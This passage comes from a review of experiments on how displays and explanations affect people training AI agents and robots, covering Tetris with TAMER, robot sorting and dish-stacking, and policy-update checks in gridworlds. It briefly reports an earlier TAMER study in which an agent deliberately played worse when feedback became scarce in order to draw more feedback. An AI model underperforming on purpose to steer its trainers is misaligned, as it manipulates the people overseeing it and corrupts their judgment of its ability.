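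Sixteen of them used the ordinary TAMER interface. Another 16 also saw a bar chart of the agent's performance, with one bar for the number of lines it had cleared in each game. The other 19 saw a bar chart of its uncertainty, with one bar for each piece. The height of each uncertainty bar was

$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.30\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

where $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are the distances, measured across the board's features, from the current board to the three most similar boards that had already received feedback. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the bar has a height of 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. Once the trainer presses a button, the current board joins the set at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the bar falls to 1.2.

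The bar falls by the same amount whichever button the trainer presses. It measures how much of the game the trainer has covered, not whether the agent's predictions are right or how close the agent is to choosing a different action. Li and colleagues chose this simple measure because they expected it to produce as much feedback as possible.

The table compares both groups with the group that saw no display:

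| Measure | Performance display | Uncertainty display |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | +220% (p < 0.02) | +128% (p = 0.05) |
| Pieces placed during training | +565% (p < 0.01) | +274% (p = 0.076) |
| Button presses | +165% (p = 0.034) | +390% (p = 0.016) |
| Lines cleared per game by the final agent | +34% (p = 0.27) | −30% (p = 0.24) |

The percentages for training and feedback come from the 2013 paper. The longer article uses phrases such as "2.2 times more", so the exact multiples are uncertain. On either reading, people with the performance display gave less than half as much feedback per piece as people with no display, while people with the uncertainty display gave 30% to 40% more. The performance display mostly kept people training for longer, and the uncertainty display made them press the buttons more often.

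The final agents cleared an average of 1,242 lines per game in the performance group, 927 in the group with no display and 645 in the uncertainty group. Neither display group differed significantly from the group with no display, so the claim in the longer article's abstract that performance increased in response to the performance display is too strong. Working backwards from the p-values, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 700 lines worse to 1,300 lines better for the effect of the performance display, and from roughly 1,100 lines worse to 500 lines better for that of the uncertainty display.

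The p-values are also one-tailed, which is hard to justify for the uncertainty display because Li and colleagues had predicted that it would improve the agents. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that displays change how much people teach, but does not settle whether either one changes how well the agent eventually plays.

### Why more feedback did not mean better agents

The uncertainty group gave the most feedback and had the worst average result, though that result could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect the display distracted people from the game. Someone who wants the bar to fall has a reason to press a button after every piece, even with no opinion about the move.

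They looked for signs of this in the boards on which people had given feedback. The three groups were similar for the first 300 pieces of feedback. After that, the uncertainty group gave feedback on a much wider variety of boards, including many where the stack was highest in the middle. The performance group kept to a narrower range. Within the uncertainty group, trainers with more focused feedback had better agents. These results don't prove that feedback on unusual boards was harmful, since a weak agent also produces unusual boards.

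Li and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a simulation. In the training records of the group with no display, they assumed that trainers had considered a move neutral if they gave it no feedback. They gave each of these moves a random positive or negative reward with probability $\varepsilon$, then trained new agents on the altered records. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty were close to those of the real uncertainty group. After the first 400 pieces, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ matched the group's uncertainty better, which suggests that people may have become more distracted once the agent stopped improving.

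The simulation shows that random presses could have produced the result, but not that people pressed at random. The researchers tried several values of $\varepsilon$ and picked the one that fitted best. People who were tired after a long session, or who praised mediocre moves to be encouraging, might have produced similar data.

In the uncertainty group, people who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire tended to train worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). This could fit the distraction account, since they may have seen the tall bars as a plea for help. But the correlation is one of 24 in the same table, and only 38 people filled in the questionnaire, so it may well be a coincidence.

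Li and colleagues also describe an earlier TAMER experiment by Knox and others, in which the agent deliberately played worse whenever feedback became rare. Trainers responded with more feedback, but their agents performed worse than ordinary TAMER agents. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent performs.

Li and colleagues summarize their results as "you get what you measure". Trainers worked on whichever measure they were shown, the agent's score or its uncertainty. The evidence supports this claim better for trainers' effort than for agents' performance, where the results were weak.

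These results also don't imply that agents should hide their uncertainty. In Sophie's Kitchen, the agent's gaze showed players which options were nearly tied, and they could respond by choosing between them. The Tetris bar showed only that the trainer had not commented on similar boards, and the quickest way to lower it was to give any feedback at all. Showing how close the two best placements were might have drawn trainers' attention to moves that needed a decision, though they might have tried to shrink that bar too.

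### Whether explanations make an agent easier to understand

The displays in these experiments gave no reasons for the agent's choices. Explanations that give reasons can improve a trainer's feedback only if they first make the agent easier to understand, and the evidence that they do so is mixed.

In the strategy game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, only saliency maps and reward bars together gave a significant benefit (p = 0.005), though each may still have helped on its own. When the researchers pooled the groups, participants who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave a weaker result (p = 0.086). The bars may account for most of the combined benefit, and the experiment does not show that adding maps to them helped.

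Different explanations also seemed to teach people different things. Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Participants also predicted which of four areas the agent would attack at each of 14 points in the game. They saw the explanation only after each prediction, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier explanations. Their accuracy varied widely between decisions but did not improve over the session. On three of the decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen, while people with none used simple rules, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest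 enemy.

Seeing both explanations also added more time than the maps and the bars added separately, combined. People had eight minutes for most decisions, and the group with both explanations accounted for 63% of the timeouts. Someone training an agent as it plays would usually have only seconds for each decision.

### Diagnosing a robot that cannot make coffee

A more recent experiment, by Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, found much larger benefits with a different kind of explanation. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after each action. They added a second network that works backwards, predicting the earlier situation from a later situation and an action.

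Suppose a robot learned to make coffee with a stove on its left, and someone has since moved the stove. The robot goes to the old spot and fails. The user wanted it to use the stove, so the world model predicts the result of using it. The second network then produces a picture of the situation in which the robot would have used the stove. If the picture shows the stove on the left, the user can work out that the robot failed because someone moved it.

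Seventy people watched videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee in four altered versions of its surroundings. The recipes were deliberately strange, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants could not work out the answer from common sense. Everyone saw four still images from each video, and 37 people also saw, beside each image, a picture of what the agent had expected. Participants then tried to identify the problem by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being right.

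| What had happened | Correct with expected scenes | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four problems | 65% | 27% |

The difference was significant for every problem. People who saw the expected scenes also reported a lower workload on the NASA-TLX and took no longer (3.55 minutes per problem against 3.68). In the explainable active learning experiment, by contrast, explanations were associated with a higher workload among people with some AI experience. One likely reason is that the pictures nearly answered the question participants were asked, whereas Ghai and colleagues' bars gave people something extra to judge.

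The pictures may have made the problem too easy to find. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a single unchanging layout so that it would fail when anything moved. Such an agent mostly expects the layout it was trained in, so participants could probably find the problem by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original layout might have helped them just as much. An agent with more varied training would have less specific expectations. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions depend on how well the world models have been trained.

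People who saw the expected scenes also reported more trust (p = 0.034), though in all four videos the robot either failed or made the coffee inefficiently. More trust in such a robot is not obviously good. But the questionnaire mentions being wary of "the tool", so some people may have been rating the reports that helped them find the fault. The experiment had no reliable robot for comparison, so it cannot show whether trust depended on the agent's quality.

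### From understanding an agent to teaching it

The coffee experiment, like the strategy game experiment, measured people's understanding rather than their teaching. Singh and colleagues designed their explanations for people who cannot retrain an agent but might change its surroundings, for example by moving the stove back. They did not test whether people could make such changes.

Someone who understands an agent may still not teach it better, though it seems reasonable to expect that they would. A trainer who has worked out that the robot relies on the stove's position still has to express this through the available feedback, and with two buttons can only punish each walk to the wrong spot. A TAMER agent might learn from this to look for the stove, or just to avoid that spot, depending on which features it can use. The trainer's conclusion may also go out of date, because a live agent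 changes with each reward.

The experiments with live agents give some reason to doubt that better-informed trainers produce better agents. Players in Sophie's Kitchen came to understand the robot better over time and so gave more rewards, but Q-learning benefits less from rewards at that later stage. In the Tetris experiment, some trainers saw the agent's uncertainty and others did not, and there is no sign that seeing it improved the agents.

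None of these experiments showed people reward bars, saliency maps or expected scenes while they were rewarding a live agent, so they leave open whether knowing an agent's reasons leads to better rewards. Testing this would probably take a large experiment. In the Tetris experiment, judging by the published p-values, the standard deviation among agents in the same group was roughly 1,400 lines. With that much variation, reliably detecting an improvement of 315 lines, the difference between the performance group and the group with no display, would take about 300 trainers per group instead of 16.

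## Experiments in which robots show what they have learned from demonstrations

Trainers who give only rewards can tell an agent that a move was bad, but they would need a demonstration to show it a better one. In reward learning, the robot infers from the teacher's actions which features of the task the teacher cares about. It starts with many possible sets of weights for those features, calculates how likely the teacher's action would be under each set, and gives more probability to the sets that make the action likely. It can learn from the teacher's answers to questions in the same way.

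Suppose a robot is learning to sort objects into three bins. It assigns a 90% probability to the rule "use the nearest bin" and 10% to the rule "match the shape". To allow for mistakes, it assumes that a teacher follows the true rule 90% of the time and picks each of the other two bins 5% of the time. The teacher then takes an object whose nearest bin has the wrong shape and puts it in the bin that matches. This choice is 18 times as likely under the shape rule as under the nearest-bin rule, so the probability of the shape rule rises from 10% to 67%. If the nearest bin had also matched the object's shape, the robot would have learned nothing about which rule is true. A teacher who doesn't know the robot's probabilities can easily waste demonstrations on such objects.

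### Showing the predicted next action

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, tested a way of giving teachers this information while they demonstrate. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it expects the teacher to choose, moving faster the more confident it is. When each action has a certain outcome, the speed is

$$v = v_{\max}\, p(\hat{a})$$

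where $\hat{a}$ is the action the robot predicts and $p(\hat{a})$ is the probability it gives to that action. In the example, the robot at first gives the nearest bin a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815, so it turns towards the wrong bin at about 82% of full speed. For a similar object after the demonstration, it turns towards the matching bin at about 62%.

In the main experiment, 87 people from Mechanical Turk taught an on-screen character to sort two rings of objects. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Participants had to make sure the character learned both rules from as few examples as possible. Everyone taught once without feedback and then once with it.

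The effect of feedback depended on the learner. When people taught a learner that was strongly biased towards the nearest bin, feedback led them to demonstrate more outer-ring objects, and the learner performed better. For others, who taught a learner with no initial bias, feedback made no difference to the learner's performance, but they judged more accurately what it had learned.

A third type of learner could not take shape into account, so it could never learn the outer-ring rule. People saw its wrong predictions and kept demonstrating outer-ring objects until they realized that it would not improve. They gave more examples than they had without feedback, but the learner performed worse, possibly because the extra examples disturbed what it had learned about the inner ring. However, feedback also made people much better at recognizing that the learner had not learned the outer-ring rule,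 which would matter if they were deciding whether to use it.

The performance results are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Eighty-seven people teaching twice would produce 174 final scores, but the reported degrees of freedom imply nearly 2,000 observations, so the analysis seems to have counted every example separately. Everyone also had feedback in their second session, so practice could account for some of the apparent effect of feedback. But practice alone doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should also have helped the people who taught the unbiased learner.

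Huang and colleagues then replaced the on-screen character with a real robot that turned its head towards the predicted bin. Seventeen students taught it, again starting without feedback. The researchers did not explain the gaze, and only nine students worked out what it meant. The other eight thought the robot was looking at where the object came from or nodding to show that it understood. The robot learned better with gaze than without it when taught by the nine students who understood the gaze (p = 0.01), but not when taught by the others.

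Even the students who misunderstood the gaze said it helped them tell what the robot knew (p = 0.049) and when to stop teaching (p = 0.036), although their teaching had not measurably improved. Almost nobody noticed that the head moved at different speeds, and in the online experiment people taught about equally well whether or not the speed varied. So teachers seem to have used the robot's prediction but not the head speed that signaled its confidence. Neither experiment included a workload questionnaire.

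### Questions that reveal what the robot has learned

A robot can also learn a reward by showing the teacher two ways of doing a task and asking which is better. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022), in *Here's What I've Learned*, point out that questions useful to the robot can mislead the teacher. In their example, a robot already knows where to stack some dishes but not how high to carry them. It might show one run where it carries the dishes low and stacks them, and another where it carries them high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns something about height from the answer, but the teacher may conclude that it doesn't know where the dishes go. It would be better for the robot to show two runs that both end with the dishes stacked, one where it carries them low all the way and one where it carries them high at first.

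To find such questions, the robot picks the question $Q$ with the highest combined score for getting and giving information:

$$Q^{*} = \arg\max_{Q}\; I(\theta^{*}; q \mid Q, b_R) + \lambda\, b_H(z^{*})$$

The first term is how much the robot expects the teacher's answer $q$ to reduce its uncertainty about the true weights $\theta^{*}$, given its current belief $b_R$. In the second term, $z^{*}$ describes what the robot has learned as the average and spread of each feature in the behaviour it would choose under its current belief, and $b_H(z^{*})$ is the probability that the teacher would give to this description after seeing the latest questions. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot considers only what it would learn from the answer, and when $\lambda$ is very high, it considers only what the teacher would learn from the question.

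To estimate the second term, the robot needs a model of how people interpret its questions. Habibian and colleagues assume that people expect questions to resemble what the robot has learned, so people infer that the robot is sure about a feature that stays the same in both runs and unsure about one that varies. Suppose the robot has settled on a distance of 0 from the stack, while its estimate of the right height has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.3. If the robot stacks the dishes in both runs, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the runs match these estimates exactly. If it leaves the dishes a distance of 1 from the stack in one of the runs, the distance has an average and a spread of 0.5 instead of 0, and the teacher is less likely to guess correctly what the robot has learned.

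As teaching goes on, each consistent answer leaves less for the robot to learn, so the first term shrinks towards zero and the questions increasingly show what the robot has learned. When no uncertainty remains, both options match the learned behaviour, so the question becomes a rollout. The proof assumes that the teacher's preferences don't change and that the answers agree with them.

In an online survey, 50 people watched sets of three questions that the robot had chosen only to reveal what it had learned, and rated how sure it was about each of three features. They correctly identified the uncertain features. When the robot was unsure about both its height and its distance from a ball, people rated it about 1.4 points less sure of each, on a five-point scale, than of the third feature, which it knew. A follow-up with 50 people found no significant difference between questions that varied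 both uncertain features at once and questions that varied one at a time (p = 0.66). However, these people only watched the robot and did not teach it. Habibian and colleagues also expect that with more features, questions about all of them at once would become confusing.

Ten people then taught a real robot arm to stack dishes, mark targets and sort objects by answering eight questions per task. Each person used one robot that chose questions only for how informative they were and another that balanced the two aims. On seven-point scales, people rated the balanced questions easier to answer (5.40 against 4.12) and more revealing (5.22 against 3.12). They rated the two robots' learned behaviour about equally (5.92 against 5.47, p = 0.23), so the more revealing questions did not noticeably slow the learning. The p-values probably treat repeated ratings from the same ten people as independent.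 The study also had no objective score, because each person had their own preferences.

Another ten people could stop answering questions whenever they thought the robot was ready. The robots had usually learned the dish-stacking task after two to four questions. People stopped after about six questions from the balanced robot, but they answered all 12 from the informative one. Answering half as many questions is less work, although the researchers did not use a workload questionnaire. But both robots could learn this task, so we can't tell from this test whether people would also have stopped early with a robot that had confidently learned the wrong thing.

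A second task was supposed to test something close to this. The researchers prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up, and they report that people noticed this only when the robot asked balanced questions. But their table contradicts this, because people gave that robot an average of 6.75 out of 7 for how well it had learned the cup. The same row of numbers appears under a different question, so it is probably a copying error, and the true ratings for the cup are unknown.

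### Watching the learned policy succeed and fail

Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, let teachers watch the robot's policy between rounds of teaching. Twenty-six staff and students, apparently 13 in each group, taught a robot to cross a gridworld to one of two goals. The robot had a limited number of moves and was supposed to go to the preferred goal if it could reach it, and otherwise to the other one. It slipped sideways on 20% of moves, which made the demonstrations noisy.

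After every five demonstrations, the robot learned a reward and worked out a policy from it. Everyone saw a performance score, the percentage of squares from which this policy would reach a goal. One group also watched five runs of the policy. The proportion of failures in these runs matched the proportion across the whole board, with the number of failures rounded up. For example, if the robot succeeded from 70% of the squares, people would see three successes and two failures.

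Everyone who watched the runs reached a score of 100%, while four people who saw only the score never did. The group that watched also needed significantly fewer demonstrations. Participants' comments suggest that the score showed only that something was wrong, while the runs also showed where. One person who saw only the score gave up because it had stopped changing. One who saw the runs realized that the robot would not learn the whole task from demonstrations that all started on one side.

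Gu and colleagues also asked people to predict the robot's next move from five squares and the goal it would reach from five others:

| Average correct predictions (of five) | Saw the runs | Did not see the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| Next move, at the end | 4.00 | 3.31 |
| Goal reached, after the first round | 3.30 | 1.90 |
| Goal reached, at the end | 4.80 | 3.90 |

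All four differences were significant. When predicting the goal, people chose between the preferred goal, the other goal and no goal, so guessing would give 1.67 correct answers on average. People who had not seen any runs scored close to chance after the first round, even though they had just taught the robot. The results for goals leave out six people because of a data error. The comparison also favours the group that saw the runs, since they had apparently just watched the same policy they were predicting. They did not have to compare the policies from before and after their feedback, which is a different judgement.

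The two groups gave similar ratings for mental demand, their own understanding and their satisfaction with the robot. Participants could not compare the two versions, so these ratings may have missed a difference. But people who had seen the runs predicted more accurately and did not report understanding more, which is the opposite of what happened with the students who misread the robot's gaze.

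The score counts a run as successful if the robot reaches any goal the teacher has demonstrated, so a robot that always went to the less preferred goal could score 100%. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that watching runs helps people cover the whole board, but weaker evidence that it helps them teach a preference between goals.

Which runs people see also seems to matter. Gu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Sena and Howard in which people taught better after seeing how far the policy generalized. Seeing runs that started from places they had already taught, or had picked themselves, did not significantly help.

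### Finding the feature that demonstrations neglect

Merker and colleagues had their robot name the feature that the demonstrations seemed to have neglected, so that the teacher didn't have to diagnose the problem. The robot can't check its reward against the true one, so it looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations.

Suppose a teacher carries a mug across a table three times, passing a laptop at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The variance in distance is about 0.12. If the mug's uprightness is 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98, its variance is 0.0001. Some features naturally vary more than others, so the two variances are not directly comparable, and the robot compares each with simulated demonstrations.

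It then considers every possible set of neglected features. With four features there are 16 sets, including the empty one. For each set, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the observed variances, $\sigma_i^2$, by a prior probability for the set:

$$P(\text{set} \mid \sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_k^2) \;\propto\; P(\text{set}) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid \text{feature } i \text{ neglected or attended})$$

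The robot names the features in the most probable set. A language model supplies the prior by estimating which features a typical person would consider necessary for the task, so the robot doesn't ask about every fork on the table.

Once the teacher has given new demonstrations, the robot relies mainly on them for the feature it named and mainly on the original ones for all other features. That way, if a teacher concentrates on the laptop and lets the mug tilt, the robot should not learn that spilling coffee is fine.

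In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two features and could ask for up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified generally improved the reward faster than asking about random ones, and came close to the result of a robot that was given the right answer. Height above the table was an exception. Demonstrations that ignored height often kept the mug low anyway, so the robot performed well from the start and had little room to improve.

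### A real arm with three ways of asking

The experiment with people tested whether naming the right feature leads to better demonstrations. Twelve participants, most with some experience with robots, guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people, and repeated these aims before each condition.

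Every participant taught under all three conditions, and the researchers balanced the order. In the unguided condition, the robot only asked for a demonstration. In the rollout condition, it first moved the mug according to its current reward. In the explanation condition, it said which feature it was uncertain about and asked the person to focus on that feature. After a practice round, participants gave three demonstrations to a robot that had learned too little about distance to people, and three to one that had learned too little about distance to the laptop.

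The researchers combined these participants' new demonstrations with a fixed initial set. The robot did not diagnose the participants' own demonstrations, and its explanation always named the right feature. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to a correct explanation, not how often a robot would give one.

| Measure | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalized reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
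| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The main analysis supported the first hypothesis, that explanations would lead to better rewards (p < 0.001 against each of the other conditions). The final reward in the explanation condition was better than in the others by about 4% of the range of true rewards among the test movements.

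However, the robot used the special weighting only in the explanation condition. When Merker and colleagues left it out, the demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, almost exactly as much as those in the other two conditions. When they used the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183), though results were still slightly better with explanations. The benefit therefore seems to come largely from directing the algorithm to learn a particular feature from the new demonstrations. The experiment does not establish that explanations led people to give better demonstrations.

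Merker and colleagues defend the main comparison by arguing that the weighting assumes people focused on the named feature, which the robot can assume only if it asked them to. This fairly describes how the whole system would work, but a robot could instead detect the neglected feature, ask for ordinary demonstrations without mentioning it, and use the same weighting. The comparison with weighting in every condition is close to a test of that robot, which did not do significantly worse. With only 12 people in the comparison, though, it may still have been worse by enough to matter.

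The results did not support the second hypothesis, that explanations would reduce cognitive load (p = 0.48), and none of the separate workload scales differed significantly. An appendix mentions a trend towards lower workload with rollouts, but this doesn't match the published averages. People guided the same arm through the same motion for the same number of demonstrations in every condition, so the explanations could change what they thought about but not the amount they had to do. With only 12 people, each compared with themselves, the study could reliably detect only an average change of at least about 0.8 standard deviations of the individual changes.

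*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues) cites evidence that denser feedback can make people more aware of what a robot is doing but also demand more mental effort. A sentence that names one feature is not dense, and there was no sign of added mental effort here.

The results also did not support the third hypothesis, that people would prefer explanations. Participants who preferred rollouts liked having a concrete movement to correct, and those who preferred explanations liked being able to concentrate on one thing. One person who preferred the unguided condition said that knowing what confused the robot made them have to think more.

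People's preferences were a poor guide to what they had understood. After a rollout, they often misidentified the feature the robot needed help with, whereas after an explanation nearly all reported emphasizing the right one. Rollouts worked much better in Gu and colleagues' gridworld, perhaps because the robot's mistakes were more obvious. People saw several runs there, and a robot that never reaches a goal has clearly failed. When a single movement passes a little too close to a laptop, a viewer may think it acceptable or blame the height or angle of the mug.

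### Whether naming one gap can hide others

When the robot named one feature, people became less consistent on the others. In the task about distance to people, the spread of participants' average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large after an explanation as in the unguided condition. The spread was 1.9 times as large for the mug's uprightness and 1.5 times as large for height. In the task about the laptop, the spread doubled for distance to people and for uprightness but hardly changed for height. With only 12 people, a few unusual participants could account for some of these increases. The researchers had told participants to focus only on what the robot didn't understand, so some of the narrowing in their focus came from the instructions.

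Demonstrations became less consistent even on the feature that the explanation named. "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" directed people's attention to that distance without identifying what the robot had got wrong. Some people took it as a request to stay as far away as possible, while others demonstrated a safe working distance and moved closer than before. These responses partly cancelled out, and the average distance barely changed.

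The weighting protects the other features only if the original demonstrations covered them well. Suppose the robot assigns a 55% chance that the teacher neglected only the laptop and a 40% chance that the teacher also neglected distance to people. Its fixed sentence mentions only the laptop. The teacher then focuses less on distance to people, and the robot treats the original demonstrations as reliable on that feature. If they weren't, the second problem remains, and the teacher has less reason to look for it. The experiment could not test this because only one feature was neglected at a time and the robot always named it correctly.

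A robot that names features can't name one it doesn't measure, and its filter may remove an unusual preference that matters to this teacher. Behaviour can reveal such problems. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the learner that ignored shape could not have reported that shape was missing, but its repeated wrong predictions showed people that it was failing, although they used extra examples to find this out. The questions in Habibian and colleagues' survey could show two features the robot was uncertain about at once, and people recognized both, but these questions also depended on features the robot already measured.

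Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour to the name of the feature, which should reduce the confusion about distance. Adding several runs of the robot's current policy from different starting points might help more with problems that the robot hasn't detected. Teachers could then hear the robot's diagnosis and still might notice what it left out.

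## Experiments on judging whether feedback improved an agent

A rollout shows a teacher how a robot behaves now. After a round of feedback, the teacher also needs to know whether the robot has improved, because an update can leave its policy unchanged or make it worse. A teacher who doesn't notice this may keep the worse policy or hand the task over to the robot too soon.

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, state the problem in terms of a reward function $R^H$ that reflects the teacher's own preferences. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward the teacher can expect from it:

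$$V^H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^H(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The teacher has to judge whether $V^H(\pi_{\text{new}}) > V^H(\pi_{\text{old}})$. This is hard because the value depends on every situation the agent will meet, and the teacher sees only a few of them.

The nine-square board shows how a teacher can get this wrong. Suppose the robot loses 5 points for wet wheels, and starts in the bottom-left corner a quarter of the time and in the middle of the bottom row otherwise. Under the old policy, it crosses the wet patch from the corner, scoring −7, but takes a dry route from the middle, scoring −1. The teacher corrects it in the corner. Under the new policy, it takes a dry route from the corner, scoring −2, but crosses the patch from the middle, scoring −6. A teacher who watches it start from the corner again sees an improvement of 5 points, but its average score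 has fallen from −2.5 to −5.

### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon and colleagues tested whether people could avoid this mistake if they saw the old and new policies side by side on a well-chosen board. The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific and analysed 280, excluding those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check. The agent moved around a gridworld with coloured balls, lava and an exit. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants learned these values in a tutorial, took a short quiz and played three practice games.

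In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent play, then reviewed its moves and corrected any they disagreed with by entering the move they preferred. The system then replaced the agent's policy with one of six the researchers had trained in advance with different preferences, such as a strong or weak aversion to lava. It considered only policies close to the current one and picked the one that matched the most corrections. This rule ignored the moves participants were happy with, so the new policy could fix the corrected moves but make others worse.

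The four groups differed in what they saw after each update:

- 69 people read a notice that the agent had changed, and continued with the new policy automatically.
- 62 people watched both policies on the board where they had just given feedback.
- 76 people watched both policies on a board picked at random from a set of 18.
- 73 people watched both policies on the board where their scores differed most, which Solomon and colleagues call a salient-contrast demonstration.

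Everyone who saw a demonstration then chose whether to keep the old policy or adopt the new one. The instructions had warned them that an update could make the agent worse.

### Harmful updates and the board people saw

The researchers scored each choice in two ways. A choice was correct locally if the participant picked the policy that did better on the feedback board, and correct in general if the chosen policy had the higher average score across all 18 boards.

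People who saw the most different board made the most correct choices overall, significantly more than those who saw the same board (p = 0.003) or a random one (p < 0.0001). Their lead over the same-board group was about 12 percentage points, calculated from the test statistics. Nearly all of it came from harmful updates, where they chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group (p = 0.0002). The same-board group, who watched the agent on the board they had corrected, therefore adopted 58% of the updates that made it worse overall.

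The advantage reversed for judgements about the feedback board itself. On helpful updates, the same-board group was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the group with the most different board (p = 0.004). The two groups did not differ reliably on harmful updates. Replaying the same board shows directly whether the agent improved there, but gives little information about its behaviour elsewhere.

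These tests treat several choices by one person as independent, but this probably matters little for the main contrast. The published figures are consistent with 29 correct choices out of 69 in the same-board group and 56 out of 77 in the other. That is only about one harmful update per person, and the 31-point gap between the groups is large.

The comparisons with the notice-only group are less informative because that group had no choice to make. Its "correct choices" are just the updates that helped: 74% on the feedback board and 65% on average across boards. Any group that could reject bad updates could beat those figures by doing so, which means the comparison mixes the value of a demonstration with the value of being able to refuse an update.

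Showing a teacher only the board where the two policies' scores differ most can also mislead. Suppose a new policy scores 1 point more than the old one on 17 boards and 10 points less on the last. It is better on average, by 7/18 of a point, but the demonstration would show only the board where it did worse. The better policy will usually score higher on the board shown, because a large difference has a large effect on the average, but a teacher who sees only that board can't tell whether it is typical.

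### Final agents, delegation and satisfaction

People who made better choices ended up with better agents as a result. After five rounds, the agents of people who had seen the most different boards scored an average of 9.77 across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 in the random-board group (p = 0.037) and 8.11 in the notice-only group (p < 0.0001). Solomon and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over the same-board group on this measure, so seeing the feedback board again may have harmed the final agent less than the figures for harmful updates suggest.

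Participants then decided whether they or the agent would play one more game, with a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most different boards chose the agent most often, by about 16 percentage points over the random-board group (p = 0.02), 13 over the same-board group (p = 0.068) and 12 over the notice-only group (p = 0.078). These gaps are inferred from the test statistics. All three tests are one-tailed, and only the first difference is significant; the other two are marginal. People who had seen the most different boards also rated the agent's skill relative to their own higher, at 3.64 on a seven-point scale, against 3.13 in the same-board group and 3.09 in the notice-only group. A rating of 4 meant equally good, so all three groups still thought, on average, that they played better than the agent.

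Within this group, people who delegated had better agents than people who did not (p = 0.006), which is better evidence of calibrated trust. The other groups showed no such difference, but the researchers did not report testing whether the gap was larger in this group. Whether delegating is sensible also depends on a person's own skill, since a poor player does well to rely on a mediocre agent.

Satisfaction did not track the quality of people's decisions. Average ratings of the demonstrations were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the most different board and 4.61 for a random one, with no significant differences. On the statement that the demonstrations showed how feedback had changed the agent, the same board scored higher (5.06) than the most different board (4.55) or a random one (4.47). The same board let people see their corrections take effect, but left many of them unaware of what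 else had changed. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both the same board and the most different one, but did not test the combination.

### Finding a revealing case without knowing the reward

To find the board where two policies differed most, the researchers used the scoring rule they had given participants. A real system usually needs feedback because it doesn't know the teacher's reward. If it did, it could calculate which policy was better without asking. It could use its own estimate of the reward, but that estimate comes from the same feedback whose effect is in doubt. A robot with a wrong estimate might then look for the largest difference in something the teacher doesn't care about.

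An earlier method avoids this problem by relying on the agents' own values. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) designed it for people choosing between two finished agents, such as two self-driving cars. They argued that summarizing each agent separately is a poor way to compare them. Such summaries often show the moments when an agent's best action has a much higher Q-value than its second-best. The summaries of two competent agents may show the same moments and the same actions, even if the agents act differently elsewhere.

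Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, runs one agent and asks the other at every step what it would do. When the two choose different actions, the second agent goes its own way for a few steps while the program records it, and then returns to the point where they parted. The program repeats the process with the roles reversed. To rank the recordings, it puts both agents' values on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them to get a joint value $V$ for each state, and compares the states where the two agents ended up:

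$$\text{importance} = \left|\,V(s_{\text{first}}) - V(s_{\text{second}})\,\right|$$

If the agents value the first end state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.3 and 0.2, the joint values are 1.7 and 0.5, and the importance is 1.2. The summary consists of the five most important recordings, with some restrictions to keep them varied.

In an experiment, 74 people from Mechanical Turk compared three agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. The best agent averaged about 110,000 points and the other two 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw the disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often in all three comparisons. Those who saw separate summaries often rejected the best agent, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs in a way that looked indecisive.

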